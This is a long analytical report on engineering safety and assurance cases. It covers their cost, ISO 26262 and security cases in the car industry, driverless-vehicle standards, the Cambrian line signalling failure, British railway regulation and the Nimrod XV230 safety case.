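The Darlington figure is for an exceptionally demanding assessment, and the one for control systems is a rough estimate. Sivakumar cites SMIRK to show that making a safety case by hand takes time and a large team, but knowing that a project lasted two years doesn't tell us how many people worked on it. None of the four gives a separate cost for writing and maintaining the argument.

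A manager deciding whether to have an assurance case needs to know how much work it would add. A carmaker would analyse hazards and test its brakes even if nobody required an argument. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the braking team spends 600 hours on hazard analysis, 4,000 on tests, 300 on linking requirements to test results, 150 on writing the argument and 200 on independent assessment. The total is 5,250 hours, of which the argument takes less than 3 per cent. Someone could report that the case took 150 hours or 5,250, depending on whether they wanted to sell safety cases or oppose them.

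It is also hard to separate the cost of the safety case from the cost of making the car safe. Writing the argument is meant to expose gaps in the evidence, such as track tests that all took place on dry roads. If the team then spends another 500 hours testing on wet roads, an accountant could charge those hours to the safety case because nobody would have run the tests without it, even though the car needed them anyway.

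Surveys of practitioners haven't established what a case costs. None of the 21 questions in Almendra's survey was about hours or money. De la Vara and colleagues asked how often people had trouble estimating the effort of a change, but their research questions didn't cover how much effort it took. Companies could work out the cost from timesheets if staff recorded their time on the argument separately, but an engineer who analyses a hazard and writes the claim about it on the same day has little reason to do so.

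Other prices are also imperfect measures of what a case costs. A contract price includes the supplier's profit and may also cover the analysis behind the case. An assessor's fee leaves out the time the developer's staff spend answering questions. A regulator's impact assessment can come closer to the extra cost by comparing a new duty with what companies already do, but it is usually a forecast.

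*How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* recounts how other researchers interviewed ten engineers at three Swedish car companies in 2008, before the car industry's main safety standard required a safety case. The engineers expected a heavier workload because a safety case wouldn't replace any existing activity. They also worried that suppliers would withhold technical details to protect their intellectual property. These were predictions, and the researchers didn't measure the extra hours.

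### Do patterns and modules save money?

Reuse is the obvious way to reduce the work of building a case. One of the safety analysts whom Cheng and colleagues interviewed said he had benefited a lot from argument patterns. But filling in a pattern still takes work. *SmartGSN* describes how people who write cases search through system models for the right details and then replace the blanks by hand, which is the work its software is meant to reduce. Wei and colleagues say that dividing a case into modules promotes reuse. These are reasonable arguments that reuse should save time, but none of them comes with a comparison of hours.

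Such a comparison would have to include the time spent checking that the old argument fits the new system. Suppose a module about a radar takes 300 hours to write for one car, or 450 hours in a form that can be reused for several. If each later car needs 100 hours of checking, two cars take 550 hours with the reusable module and 600 with separate ones, so reuse saves time from the second car. If the checking takes 250 hours per car, the company doesn't recover the extra writing time until the fourth.

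The checking appears to be hard. In the survey by de la Vara and colleagues, 42 of 71 respondents (59 per cent) analysed the effects of changes to information about reused components entirely by hand. The NASA team had a related difficulty. It expected some Artemis I software to fly on Artemis II with little or no modification, so much of the evidence should have carried over. But the new assurance case was structured differently from the old collection of Jira tickets, and Whitman and colleagues called transferring the conclusions efficiently without losing anything an open problem.

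## How are assurance cases used in the car industry?

*Security Assurance Cases for Road Vehicles* (Mohamad, Åström and colleagues, 2020) reports that safety cases became common practice in the car industry after the first edition of ISO 26262 came out in 2011. Engineers disagree about how much of an argument the standard requires. On a lenient reading, a well-organised folder of documents is enough.

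### What ISO 26262 asks for

ISO 26262 covers harm caused by malfunctions in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems. Engineers apply it to one "item" at a time, such as the emergency braking function. They identify the item's hazards, set a safety goal for each, and grade the goal from A to D, where D requires the most rigorous work. The standard prescribes a long series of "work products", including hazard analyses, specifications and test reports, and calls for a safety case for any item with a graded goal. It defines a safety case as an argument, based on evidence from the work products, that the item's safety requirements "are complete and satisfied" (quoted in *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks*, 2023).

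The clause that calls for the safety case also says that it should "progressively compile the work products", and engineers on a safety mailing list disagreed about what this meant. Senden (2014), in *Safety Case Standards and Experience*, argued that the work products together were the safety case and that the standard did not prescribe an argument. Patrick Graydon, who later tested the confidence calculations with Holloway, replied that the standard's definitions are binding and define a safety case as an argument, so a company that produces only the documents does not conform. Senden then accepted that there was an argument, but only for the claim that the item's requirements were complete and met, which is weaker than the claim that the item is reasonably safe. He also thought the standard specified the documents in so much detail that it largely fixed the argument in advance.

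Graydon seems right about the wording, but Senden's second point matters more in practice. In the emergency braking example, the car may brake for a shadow although every component is working as designed. Nothing has malfunctioned, so the manufacturer could meet all its requirements under ISO 26262 and still sell a car with this hazard. A separate standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards of this kind. An engineer who wants to claim that the braking function is acceptably safe needs an argument that covers both malfunctions and hazards that arise without one.

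A safety case can become just a compilation of documents. Suppose the project plan lists 60 work products, each with an owner and a due date. The manager chases the late ones, and once all 60 have signatures, the team calls the folder its safety case. No one has had to explain why track tests with dummies show that the car will stop for a child. *Managing an ISO 26262 Safety Case* (2016) criticizes the standard for giving no practical guidance on developing the case or evaluating its argument. One practitioner interviewed for *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* also blamed standards for requiring a case without explaining how to judge confidence in it.

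A team with such a folder may still have good reasons to believe the car is safe. *Safety-Critical Adaptation in Self-Adaptive Systems* (2022) calls reasoning that people share but haven't written down an "implicit" safety case, while conceding that the term contradicts itself. An assessor can't examine unwritten reasoning, so Loba and colleagues treat the argument as a separate piece of work, which has to explain how each document contributes to the absence of unreasonable risk.

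Even a written argument may be mostly about the development process. Mohamad and colleagues cite an industrial case study in which researchers found that such arguments often displace arguments about the product. This matters because the second edition of ISO 26262 allows release for production only with sufficient evidence for confidence in functional safety, and names the safety case as a way to provide that evidence.

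None of the surveys described so far shows how many ISO 26262 cases are like this.

### What manufacturers expected in 2008

*Automotive Safety Case* (Törner and Öhman, 2008) reports on the ten Swedish interviews mentioned earlier, which took place before ISO 26262 came out. The interviewees, all potential users of a safety case, gave 18 reasons for introducing one and 21 possible uses for it. Engineers wanted help with design decisions and a definition of acceptable risk. Besides certification, they also saw uses in communication and project management.

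The interviewees' doubts were mostly practical. They worried about the extra workload, suppliers' reluctance to share technical details, legal liability, and whether their companies had people competent to write a safety case. Törner (2008), in *On Hazard Identification and Safety Cases In the Automotive Domain*, counted 85 different requirements that they placed on a safety case, most of them about efficiency.

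These totals show how many different ideas came up, so an idea that one person mentioned counts as much as one that all ten shared. Engineers who have never maintained a case can also easily imagine uses for it or overestimate the work. Still, the interviews are useful because nobody had yet told these engineers that compliance was the reason to write a case. By 2024, compliance was one of the main reasons practitioners gave.

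The prediction about suppliers was at least partly wrong. A component owner at a Swedish truck maker later told Mohamad and colleagues that suppliers of safety-critical functions such as braking usually had to explain in regular reviews how they had broken down and implemented the requirements. Some also provided safety cases, which the truck maker compared with its own to check that the claims agreed.

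### Security cases at two vehicle makers

Cars now connect to phones, the internet and each other, so manufacturers also have to show that an attacker can't easily take control of a car. Many are starting to write security cases, which are assurance cases about resistance to attack. Because the practice is new, researchers have been able to ask companies what they want from security cases while the companies are still deciding.

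Mohamad and colleagues worked with a carmaker and a truck maker, both in Sweden. Several of the researchers were employees of the two companies. The study had 28 participants, including two university researchers. Panels of experts at each company first listed what they needed from a security case. Twelve people at the truck maker then spent 45 minutes in small groups thinking up uses for one. They came up with 13, covering every stage of a vehicle's life except scrapping it. Ten security experts ranked the uses, and the researchers interviewed five people who would be involved in the most valuable ones:

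| Interviewee | Main use for the case | What they wanted | What worried them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two project and product managers | Decide whether a product is ready and plan improvements | One case per product, which each project updates | Complex vehicles; too few skilled people; support from management |
| Functional safety assessor | Find the documents needed to check compliance | A case for the whole vehicle, in pieces that one person can manage | Finding people to write, maintain and assess it |
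| Component owner | Follow up security requirements with suppliers | A shared file format and version control | Lack of practical training |
| Senior lawyer | Defend the company in court | A whole-vehicle case, written during development | Opponents using its gaps against the company |

The assessor hoped the security case would be an "umbrella document" that led to all the analyses. This would save an assessor a lot of time, but a good index would work just as well. A company that designs its case mainly for assessors could end up with another compilation of required documents. The managers wanted to use the case for something more demanding, which was to decide whether the vehicle was secure enough to ship. They said projects at the time relied mostly on experience and on test reports for some claims, which nobody had put together in a structured way.

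The lawyer explained in the interview why a company might want a thorough case and also fear having one. The company had not yet faced a lawsuit over security, but people had sued it over accidents they blamed on malfunctions. In such lawsuits, it tries to show that it followed an accepted standard and that a third party has certified its work. A security case would help, but the other side would get to read it. The company could write one after a lawsuit began, but it would then have to explain why it had not done so earlier, and the evidence would be harder to find.

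This gives engineers an incentive not to record defeaters. An engineer who writes "we have not tested this at dusk" has done what the methods ask, but the other side's lawyer could quote that sentence in court. The lawyer Mohamad and colleagues interviewed did not suggest leaving doubts out. But they interviewed only one lawyer, at one company, and it would be worth finding out what others advise.

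Both the lawyer and the assessor wanted the assurance case to cover the whole vehicle. If a lawsuit concerns a false brake command that passed through the camera, the radar and the brake controller, an assurance case for the camera alone won't settle it.

The researchers also examined 13 laws, standards and guidelines for the American, European and Chinese markets, looking for outside pressure to write a security case. Only two mentioned a security case explicitly: a draft of ISO/SAE 21434, the cybersecurity standard for road vehicles, and an earlier guideline. Two more implied one. For the other nine, the researchers judged that a case would merely be useful for showing compliance. Those nine included the draft United Nations regulations on vehicle cybersecurity and software updates.

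### Who looks after the evidence

In *Managing security evidence in safety-critical organizations* (2024), Mohamad, Steghöfer and colleagues then studied how companies handle the evidence itself. They interviewed 12 people at six companies: a carmaker, a truck maker, an automotive parts supplier, a company that makes engineering tools for the car industry, and two medical technology firms. Most of the interviewees had more than ten years' experience in their industries. Many of the companies the researchers approached in Europe and the US replied that they had nobody working on the subject yet, so the six that took part are probably ahead of the rest.

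Even so, the interviewees described their practice as immature. Teams produced plenty of material that could support a security claim, such as risk analyses, code reviews and the results of simulated attacks. But they often didn't think of it as evidence and managed it like any other development document. A team might delete an old test report without knowing that someone else's argument depended on it.

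Ownership was also unclear. Developers usually created the evidence and kept it up to date. The owner could be the person responsible for the product or, in companies with such a role, the person responsible for a particular risk. The two roles could overlap. Security officers and managers checked that the work happened. At one company, the legal team also collected evidence, but only in response to a lawsuit.

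The carmaker and the truck maker both kept their evidence in separate stores belonging to projects or teams. This makes it easy to control who sees what, but hard to gather all the evidence about a function that involves several systems. A central store would make gathering it easier but would create a security risk, because evidence of how a vehicle resists attack would be useful to an attacker. Interviewees at three companies preferred a tool that holds only links and leaves the evidence where it is. The carmaker was also considering a mixture, with the most frequently used evidence in a shared store.

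Most worryingly, companies had no definite process for deciding whether a piece of evidence was good enough for the claim it supported, although they did measure some things, such as how much of the code their tests covered. People often trusted evidence because they trusted whoever had produced it. That is often sensible, but it fails when the trusted person changes jobs or makes a mistake, and an outside assessor has no basis for the same trust.

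Suppliers make all of this harder. An interviewee at the truck maker said the company "can never blame the supplier" when something goes wrong, so it audits suppliers, asks for their certificates and sometimes analyses risks jointly with them. Suppliers may consider the details too sensitive to share, much as the engineers of 2008 had feared. A vehicle may also be on the road for 15 to 20 years, and throughout that time the manufacturer will want its suppliers to explain their software whenever someone discovers a new weakness in it.

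Mohamad and colleagues conclude that the main difficulties are organisational rather than technical, and that the greatest is a shortage of skilled people. Twelve interviews at six companies can't show how common each problem is, but the conclusion is plausible because the interviewees had access to tools and still didn't know who should decide whether the evidence was sufficient.

Researchers have offered companies little ready-to-use help. *Security Assurance Cases* reviewed 51 papers and found many reasons to write a security case but little tested guidance on building and maintaining one. *Understanding, Implementing, and Supporting Security Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Domains* proposes a method called CASCADE, which organises the argument around the things an attacker might target and includes checks on the quality of the case. Security experts at a vehicle maker thought it would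 suit their development process. A study at a medical device manufacturer found that the company would need a new role and changes to its design reviews to use it. Both evaluations assessed how well the method fits a company, so they don't show whether it would make vehicles more secure.

### Driverless vehicles and UL 4600

A driverless car has no driver to take over when the software misjudges a situation, and there is no long history of similar cars on which to base detailed rules. Bishop and colleagues recommended an explicit argument for this kind of system. The standard UL 4600, first published in 2020, centers on such an argument. *Safety-Critical Adaptation in Self-Adaptive Systems* describes the standard as prescribing the content of safety cases for autonomous vehicles.

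UL 4600 contains long lists of topics that the case has to address, and the developer decides how to argue each one. It doesn't set a maximum crash rate or a minimum number of test miles. The lists work as a checklist of things that earlier developers forgot. Suppose an item covers people whose shape or movement is unusual. The braking team might realise that all its dummies stood upright, and add tests with a wheelchair user and a child on a scooter.

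Like any checklist, UL 4600 can be filled in mechanically, perhaps by writing "covered by track tests" beside item after item. It is most useful to a developer who has already written an argument and wants to find what is missing from it.

### What developers have published

Aurora, which develops driverless trucks, published an outline of its safety case in 2021. The case's top claim is that Aurora's vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads. Five claims below it concern how well the vehicle drives, how it copes with faults, how the company learns from experience, how the vehicle withstands misuse and attack, and whether the company is trustworthy. In spring 2025 Aurora announced that it had completed the case for driverless trucks between Dallas and Houston, and it began carrying freight on that route. By Aurora's account, the case supported its decision to launch.

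In 2023 Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, published a description of how it builds and judges its assurance case. The description is not the case itself. The company aims to show that there is no unreasonable risk, and it considers hazards from the vehicle's design, its driving behaviour and the running of the service.

An outsider can use Aurora's outline to ask whether the claims cover enough, and Waymo's description to ask whether the method is sensible. Neither document contains the full evidence, an assessor's objections or the company's answers. Readers therefore can't tell whether anyone independent tried hard to find fault with either company's case, or whether a bad test result ever delayed a launch.

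### When the law asks for a case

Regulators are moving towards requiring a safety case for driverless vehicles. In January 2026, a United Nations working party agreed a draft regulation on automated driving. The draft would require manufacturers to present a safety case and have their safety management audited. Many countries apply UN vehicle regulations when they approve new models.

In Britain, the Law Commissions recommended in 2022 that companies submit a safety case when they apply to have a self-driving vehicle authorised. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 created the authorisation scheme but left the detailed requirements to later regulations. California's Department of Motor Vehicles proposed in 2025 that manufacturers submit a safety case to get a permit.

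If companies had a legal duty to submit a safety case, the argument would go to a regulator who can refuse permission. The public might still not see it, since companies can ask regulators to keep commercial information confidential. The effect of the duty would also depend heavily on whether the regulator employs enough people who can read a case critically, and on whether the company must resubmit it after a serious problem.

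### Waymo's freeway suspensions

Waymo had such a problem in November 2026. California barred its driverless cars from freeways on 11 November, after several of them entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides across the country for the second time that year, Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*. Its service on city streets continued. By the end of the month, it had also issued two safety recalls, one of which did not yet have a fix, according to Carscoops in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

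Waymo said that the freeway incidents caused no collisions or injuries. It analysed more than 270 million driverless miles and found that its cars were involved in 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. This is strong evidence for a general claim about injuries, but much weaker evidence that the cars recognise closed roads, because closures make up a tiny part of those miles and a car can drive into one without hurting anybody. A safety case needs a separate claim that the cars recognise closures, and the incidents are evidence against that claim.

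Pausing freeway rides has the same practical effect as narrowing the top claim to city streets. Under the methods, Waymo should also check which other parts of the argument the fault weakens. City streets have construction sites and police roadblocks too, so the engineers would need a reason to believe the fault is confined to freeways.

The ban, the pause and the recalls don't show whether Waymo did any of this. The regulator and the company reacted to an operating problem, and both could have done so without consulting the safety case. A recall notice describes a defect and its remedy, but doesn't have to identify the claim that turned out to be false. Waymo could answer the question without disclosing its software by publishing a dated list of the claims it withdrew or narrowed and the evidence it would need to restore them.

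## How are safety cases used on the railways?

Railway engineers write safety cases for new signalling systems, and the European standard EN 50129 sets their structure. From 1994 to 2006, British law also required the companies that ran the trains, stations and track to have safety cases for their operations.

EN 50129 leaves less room than ISO 26262 for disagreement about what a safety case contains. The 2003 and 2018 editions divide it into six parts:

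1. Definition of the system: exactly which equipment and software versions the case covers.
2. Quality management report: how the developers organised their work to avoid mistakes.
3. Safety management report: how they identified hazards, set safety requirements and checked them, with the hazard log.
4. Technical safety report: why the design is safe, including what happens when a component fails.
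5. Related safety cases: the other cases that this one relies on.
6. Conclusion.

Part 4 contains most of the argument about the product, while parts 2 and 3 are about the process. An assessor can easily see if a part is missing, but as with ISO 26262, a complete set of documents may still lack an argument. National regulators may also prescribe a structure. Ireland's rail regulator, the CRR, expects a project's case to include every section on its list. It counts the annexes and any documents cited in the case as part of the case.

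A new edition of BS EN 50129 came out in May 2026, with updated requirements on cybersecurity, software tools and safety tests. The 2018 edition remains available until May 2029, according to BSI's *BS EN 50129:2026* (2026). A partly upgraded signalling system may contain parts that comply with different editions.

### How one case relies on another

A signalling supplier sells much the same equipment to many railways and doesn't want to argue from scratch each time. EN 50129 therefore provides for several types of case, which Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB) describes in *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019):

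- A generic product safety case covers a reusable product wherever a railway might install it.
- A generic application safety case covers a set of products working together in a particular type of application.
- A specific application safety case covers one installation, with separate parts for its design and its physical construction.

Under the standard, a railway in one country can accept a generic case that a railway in another country has approved. A case for a specific installation doesn't transfer this way because it depends on the local track, staff and rules.

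A product's safety case has to pass on the conditions for using the product safely, known as safety-related application conditions or exported conditions. For example, an axle counter detects trains by counting the wheels that enter and leave a stretch of track, and it may lose the count if its power fails. Its safety case could therefore require staff to make sure the track is empty after a reset, before they let a train in at normal speed.

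The engineers writing the generic application case can meet this condition in the design, perhaps by making the first train after a reset go slowly. Or they can pass it on to the specific installation, whose case should then refer to an instruction for the local signallers. Engineers use Part 5 of a case to show that they have either met each inherited condition or passed it on. If nobody writes the instruction, the axle counter still works as described in its own case, but a signaller may send a train into an occupied section.

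### What the independent safety assessor checks

The assessor reads the safety case and the documents behind it, and records what is wrong or missing. Lloyd's Register Rail assessed the safety case for the signalling on the Cambrian lines in Wales and graded its findings by how serious they were for safety. A panel of experts chaired by Network Rail, the company that owns the track, then decided whether to accept the case. Ricardo, which succeeded Lloyd's Register Rail, later told RAIB that it now checks more systematically that developers have identified all reasonably foreseeable hazards, written down their assumptions and produced evidence for every safety requirement.

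EN 50129 mostly leaves open who does the work, as long as the roles are independent. The company that needs the approval, usually the railway or its supplier, normally appoints and pays the assessor. An assessor who hopes for more work from the same client therefore has some reason not to raise objections. On the Cambrian project, Network Rail set the assessor's duties, but RAIB didn't report who paid. Its findings suggest that each reviewer relied on somebody else having checked the software properly, which is a different problem.

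### What failed on the Cambrian line

The Cambrian lines have had no conventional trackside signals since 2011. A computer called the radio block centre sends each train permission to proceed and a maximum speed, which appear on a screen in the cab. Signallers enter temporary speed restrictions on a separate system called GEST, which passes them to the radio block centre.

A restart erased these restrictions from the radio block centre's memory, and the centre was restarting itself 10 to 12 times a year. After each restart, GEST was meant to send them again. The specification required speed restrictions to meet safety integrity level 4, the strictest of four levels, which corresponds to about one dangerous failure in a billion hours. GEST had been designed only for level 2, so the supplier, Ansaldo STS, added a human check. Before trains could run again, a signaller had to compare the restrictions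 on the GEST screen with a printed list and click a button.

When the radio block centre restarted just after 11 pm on 19 October 2017, one part of the GEST software, the Operation thread, had already stopped. This thread sent restrictions to the radio block centre and updated the screen to show which ones the centre was holding. Because the thread had stopped, the centre received no restrictions, but the screen still showed the old ones with green flags. The signallers therefore had good reason to click the button, which should have been disabled.

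The next morning, three trains ran over the line without their drivers reporting anything wrong. At about 10:02 the fourth passed through a 30 km/h restriction at about 80 km/h, and its driver reported a fault. Nobody was hurt. All seven missing restrictions were meant to give people at level crossings enough time to see a train coming. Someone who can see 200 metres along the track has 24 seconds before a train at 30 km/h arrives, but 9 seconds at 80 km/h.

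The check would have worked if the screen had received its information by a separate route. Suppose, using invented numbers, that GEST silently fails to send the restrictions after one restart in 10,000, and the screen wrongly shows them as present after one in 1,000. If the two faults are independent, they coincide once in 10 million restarts, or about once in 900,000 years at 11 restarts a year. If one stopped thread causes both, they coincide once in 10,000 restarts, or about once in 900 years. The calculation leaves out mistakes by the signaller, but it shows how much the safety case depended on the two routes being separate.

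RAIB concluded that a corrupted database had probably stopped the thread. RAIB couldn't be certain, because staff had deleted the database and overwritten the logs while trying to get the trains running again. Ansaldo's engineers had to build a replica in France to work out what had happened.

### What the safety documents had covered

Ansaldo had foreseen the hazard. The hazard log for GEST listed a failure to display the correct restrictions, and there was a safety requirement that the screen must always agree with the radio block centre. But neither the system requirements nor the software specification included the need for the information to reach the screen by a separate route. Ansaldo's engineers in France wrote the specification, and a team in Spain wrote the software. RAIB thinks the Spanish team probably didn't know that the routes had to be separate.

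Several organisations then had a chance to notice:

| Who checked | What they examined | How they missed the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Ansaldo's hazard analysts | Ways the screen could be wrong | They didn't notice that sending and displaying restrictions relied on one thread |
| Ansaldo's testers | Whether the screen agreed with the radio block centre | The relevant test didn't cover a software failure of this kind |
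| SNCF, the French state railway | A safety analysis of a French high-speed line's signalling | The French design changed after the review |
| Lloyd's Register Rail | The Cambrian safety case | It accepted SNCF's review as an independent assessment of GEST |
| Network Rail | The safety case and specifications | It probably lacked the experience to criticise the detailed requirements |
| The body that certified compliance with European interoperability rules | The equipment those rules covered | It didn't have to examine GEST in detail |

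SNCF appears in the table because Ansaldo was developing GEST at the same time for a high-speed line between Paris and Strasbourg. Much of the Cambrian safety case relied on the French project and an analysis of the differences between the two. Network Rail countersigned a report which stated that the French version met its safety requirements but did not mention that the French version's design was unfinished.

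A later change to the French design removed the hazard by accident. On the French line, track maintenance staff entered the restrictions from a different building, so after every restart the signallers would have had to ask them to check the screen. To avoid this inconvenience, the engineers moved the restrictions into memory that survives a restart. The Cambrian system kept the old memory. Ansaldo could have changed it later, but thought the signallers' check made the change unnecessary.

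Lloyd's Register Rail came close to discovering the problem. It raised a finding in its most serious category because it had seen no independent assessment of the French version of GEST. Ansaldo replied that GEST had no product safety case because SNCF hadn't asked for one, and sent SNCF's review of a document about the whole French signalling system. The review contained five points about GEST, all of them resolved, so Lloyd's Register Rail closed its finding. It could have asked for more evidence or left the finding open for Network Rail's panel, which RAIB says might then have demanded further assurance.

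RAIB also concludes that a rigorous generic product safety case would probably have exposed the fault. It would have had to state the conditions under which GEST was safe, and one of those was a separate route to the screen. But Ansaldo would have written this case too, and its hazard analysts had already missed the shared thread, so they might have missed it again. Hitachi, which later took over Ansaldo, told RAIB that a product case would have been impossible because GEST ran on commercially available hardware and software.

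The Cambrian engineers analysed how their system differed from the French one, but they also needed someone to tell them when the French system changed.

### What the investigators recommended

RAIB made five recommendations. Network Rail should adopt a mandatory procedure for its own role when it buys safety-critical software, including what to do when a supplier relies on an earlier approval. It should also share lessons from software failures more widely and make sure staff on the Cambrian lines save the data that investigators need. Hitachi should review how it identifies and checks software safety requirements, and provide a technical fix so that the correct restrictions are in place after a restart.

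RAIB also reminded assessors to find out what another reviewer examined before accepting their conclusions, and to check that a product's earlier use was comparable. This is good advice, but it takes time to follow because the assessor has to read the French review, find out which version it covered and ask what has changed since.

Until the fix was ready, the control centre relied on procedures. At first, staff re-entered every restriction by hand after a restart and sent out a test train. Later they triggered a second restart and checked the upload in a separate data log, which gave them the independent check that the GEST screen had not provided. Maintenance staff also confirmed every day that trains were receiving the restrictions.

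The regulator, the Office of Rail and Road (ORR), reported in *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2020) that by December 2020 Hitachi had reviewed its processes as recommended, but work on the other four recommendations continued. ORR closed the recommendation for a technical fix only in March 2024, more than six years after the incident, as Stewart told RAIB in *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2024).

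### Safety cases for railway companies

A signalling safety case covers equipment, but Britain also required safety cases that covered railway companies. These described how a company ran trains or stations, or managed the track, and how it controlled the risks. *The Railways (Safety Case) Regulations 1994* (1994) came into force on 28 February of that year, as the government was splitting up and privatising the national railway. With track and trains run by different companies, each company had to show how it would operate safely and then follow its safety case.

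Originally, the Health and Safety Executive, the government's safety regulator, judged the safety case of Railtrack, which owned the track, and Railtrack judged those of the train operators. On 5 October 1999 two passenger trains collided head-on at Ladbroke Grove in west London, killing 31 people and injuring more than 350, according to ORR. Critics objected that Railtrack, a commercial company, shouldn't be approving its customers' safety cases. New regulations in 2000 made the Health and Safety Executive responsible for approving them instead.

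These changed who approved safety cases but didn't remove the need for them. In 2006 the government replaced the safety case regime with a requirement for a safety management system, meaning a company's documented arrangements for controlling its risks. Main-line operators still had to submit these arrangements to the regulator, now ORR, and couldn't run trains without its certificate.

The main reason officials gave was European law. The Department for Transport's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Railways and Other Guided Transport Systems (Safety) Regulations* (2006) explains that a European directive required safety management systems and certificates, so that railways in different countries would work under similar rules and trains could cross borders more easily. Officials also merged several sets of British regulations into one. They wanted regulation to be in proportion to the risk,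 so they ended the regulator's direct approval of new vehicles and equipment, which they didn't consider a high-risk area.

The new rules were also meant to reduce paperwork. Infrasite's *New safety regulations for railways* reported that ORR's chief executive, Bill Emery, said they would reduce bureaucracy. The government expected companies to save time eventually because they could adapt their arrangements to their size and complexity, though RPC's *Railways and other guided transport systems* (2016) notes that it also expected costs from the change. The government's estimate for the new regulations as a whole was £5.0 million to £9.4 million a year, which doesn't show what the old safety cases had cost.

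Under the old regime, train operators had to comply with the safety case of Network Rail, which had replaced Railtrack. This gave Network Rail authority over the companies using its track, and it wanted to keep the obligation. The Department for Transport refused because the directive required the companies to cooperate as equals.

None of these reasons is a finding that safety cases had failed. In its *Post Implementation Review of the Railways and Other Guided Transport Systems (Safety)* (2016), the Department for Transport called the new requirement "similar" to the old one. But the two differ in what the company has to demonstrate. A safety management system can describe who inspects the track and how often without arguing that the inspections are enough.

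The same review found that the new regulations were working well. In a 2015 survey, 71 per cent of the 56 respondents agreed, while some of the smaller operators complained about costs and paperwork. The respondents were companies subject to the rules, and they made up about a sixth of the 338 such companies, so their approval is weak evidence about safety. The survey also covered the regulations as a whole, so it can't show whether operators controlled their risks better or worse once they no longer had to write a safety case.

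## How are safety cases used in defence?

Britain's armed forces adopted safety cases a few years before its railway companies stopped using them. From September 2002, regulations required one for military aircraft and other major equipment, including types that had been in service for decades. In 2006 a Nimrod, a Royal Air Force (RAF) reconnaissance aircraft with a recently completed safety case, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The inquiry that followed produced probably the most detailed public account of how a safety case can fail.

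### Who writes, checks and accepts a case

Defence Standard 00-056 requires a safety case to be "compelling, comprehensible and valid". Under the Ministry of Defence's process, the project and its safety panel review the safety case report, people inside and outside the project approve it, and regulators or certification bodies endorse it. The ministry's guidance on trials also requires safety assurance before any service personnel help to test new equipment.

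Military aviation has more detailed rules, which the Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* explains. An air system is an aircraft and the ground equipment it needs to operate safely. The safety case's top claim is that the system is safe to operate and that people are operating it safely. In civil aviation, the manufacturer, the maintenance company and the airline each make their own argument, which works because airliners fly in stable, well-understood conditions. A military aircraft may get a new and more dangerous job, so the authority wants one argument that covers the machine, the people and the setting.

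The case has a named owner at every stage:

| Stage | Owner of the case | What the owner has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Concept | The official responsible for the purchase | The aircraft could be managed safely throughout its life |
| Assessment | The same official | Safety requirements have influenced the choice of design |
| Test flying | The commander or contractor's manager responsible for the test flights | The risks of the test flights are tolerable and ALARP |
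| Service | The commander or contractor's manager responsible for operating the aircraft | The risks of normal operations are tolerable and ALARP |

At each stage the owner produces a safety case report that needs endorsement. The ministry both creates the risk and regulates it, so the authority is organisationally separate from the people who write the case. But it is less independent of them than the railway regulator is of a train operator, because the authority and the air force both ultimately answer to the Defence Secretary.

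The authority offers no template, to stop people filling one in without thinking. It does give a worked example, which includes the claim that aircrew get enough practice. To support that claim, the owner needs both a flying plan with enough hours in it and evidence that crews actually flew those hours, from logbooks and records of aircraft availability.

### The loss of XV230

The Nimrod was derived from the Comet airliner, and XV230 was the first to enter RAF service, in October 1969. On 2 September 2006 it refuelled in the air and turned towards its surveillance area. Eleven minutes after refuelling, the crew got warnings of fire in the bomb bay and smoke under the floor, according to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*. Within a minute the fire had breached the pressure hull. The crew turned towards Kandahar, but their last radio contact came five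 minutes after the first warning. A Harrier pilot flying above them then reported that the aircraft had exploded.

The government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister who specialised in aviation, to investigate the wider causes. He published *The Nimrod Review* (2009) after about 20 months. He concluded that fuel had most likely overflowed from a tank during refuelling and run back along the fuselage into the No. 7 Tank Dry Bay, a compartment the crew could not reach. There it met the cross-feed duct, a pipe carrying air at about 400 degrees.

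The review's executive summary, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod XV230*, traces the danger to three design decisions. Hawker Siddeley fitted the duct in about 1969. British Aerospace connected an extra air-conditioning pack to it in about 1979 and fitted permanent in-flight refuelling equipment in about 1989.

If the overflow explanation is right, nothing on the aircraft malfunctioned. The valve released excess fuel and the duct carried hot air, both as designed. The hazard came from how close together they were, so a list of component failures would not have revealed it. Haddon-Cave thought the next most likely source of the fuel was a leaking coupling, which would count as a malfunction.

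### How the Nimrod safety case was written

The ministry's Nimrod project team commissioned the case from BAE Systems, the successor to the companies that had designed the aircraft. BAE Systems did the first two phases and the project team did the third, between 2001 and 2005. The case cost £400,000, according to Aerossurance.

Not all safety cases were outsourced. The Ministry of Defence's own project team produced the *Tornado Safety Case* (2004) for a combat aircraft. But the document's stated purpose was to record the reasoning behind the project's safety management arrangements and show who contributed to them, which suggests that safety cases written in-house can also focus more on the organisation than on the aircraft.

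BAE Systems left 40 per cent of the Nimrod's hazards "open", meaning work on them was unfinished, and 30 per cent "unclassified", meaning nobody had assigned them a level of risk. The two groups overlapped, and Hazard H73, a fire caused by the cross-feed duct, was in both. Many of the open hazards had only a vague recommendation for further work.

At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the impression that it had finished the Nimrod safety case. The review found that the company deliberately did not tell the ministry how many hazards remained. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers, Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled that the sign-off took place "during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon".

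The defence technology company QinetiQ was supposed to give independent advice, but it never clarified its role. It sent a poorly briefed representative to the most important handover meeting and later signed off the work without having read any of BAE Systems' reports. The project team had never properly appointed an independent safety adviser to audit the case. Nobody had therefore checked the case independently, although QinetiQ's name on it suggested that someone had.

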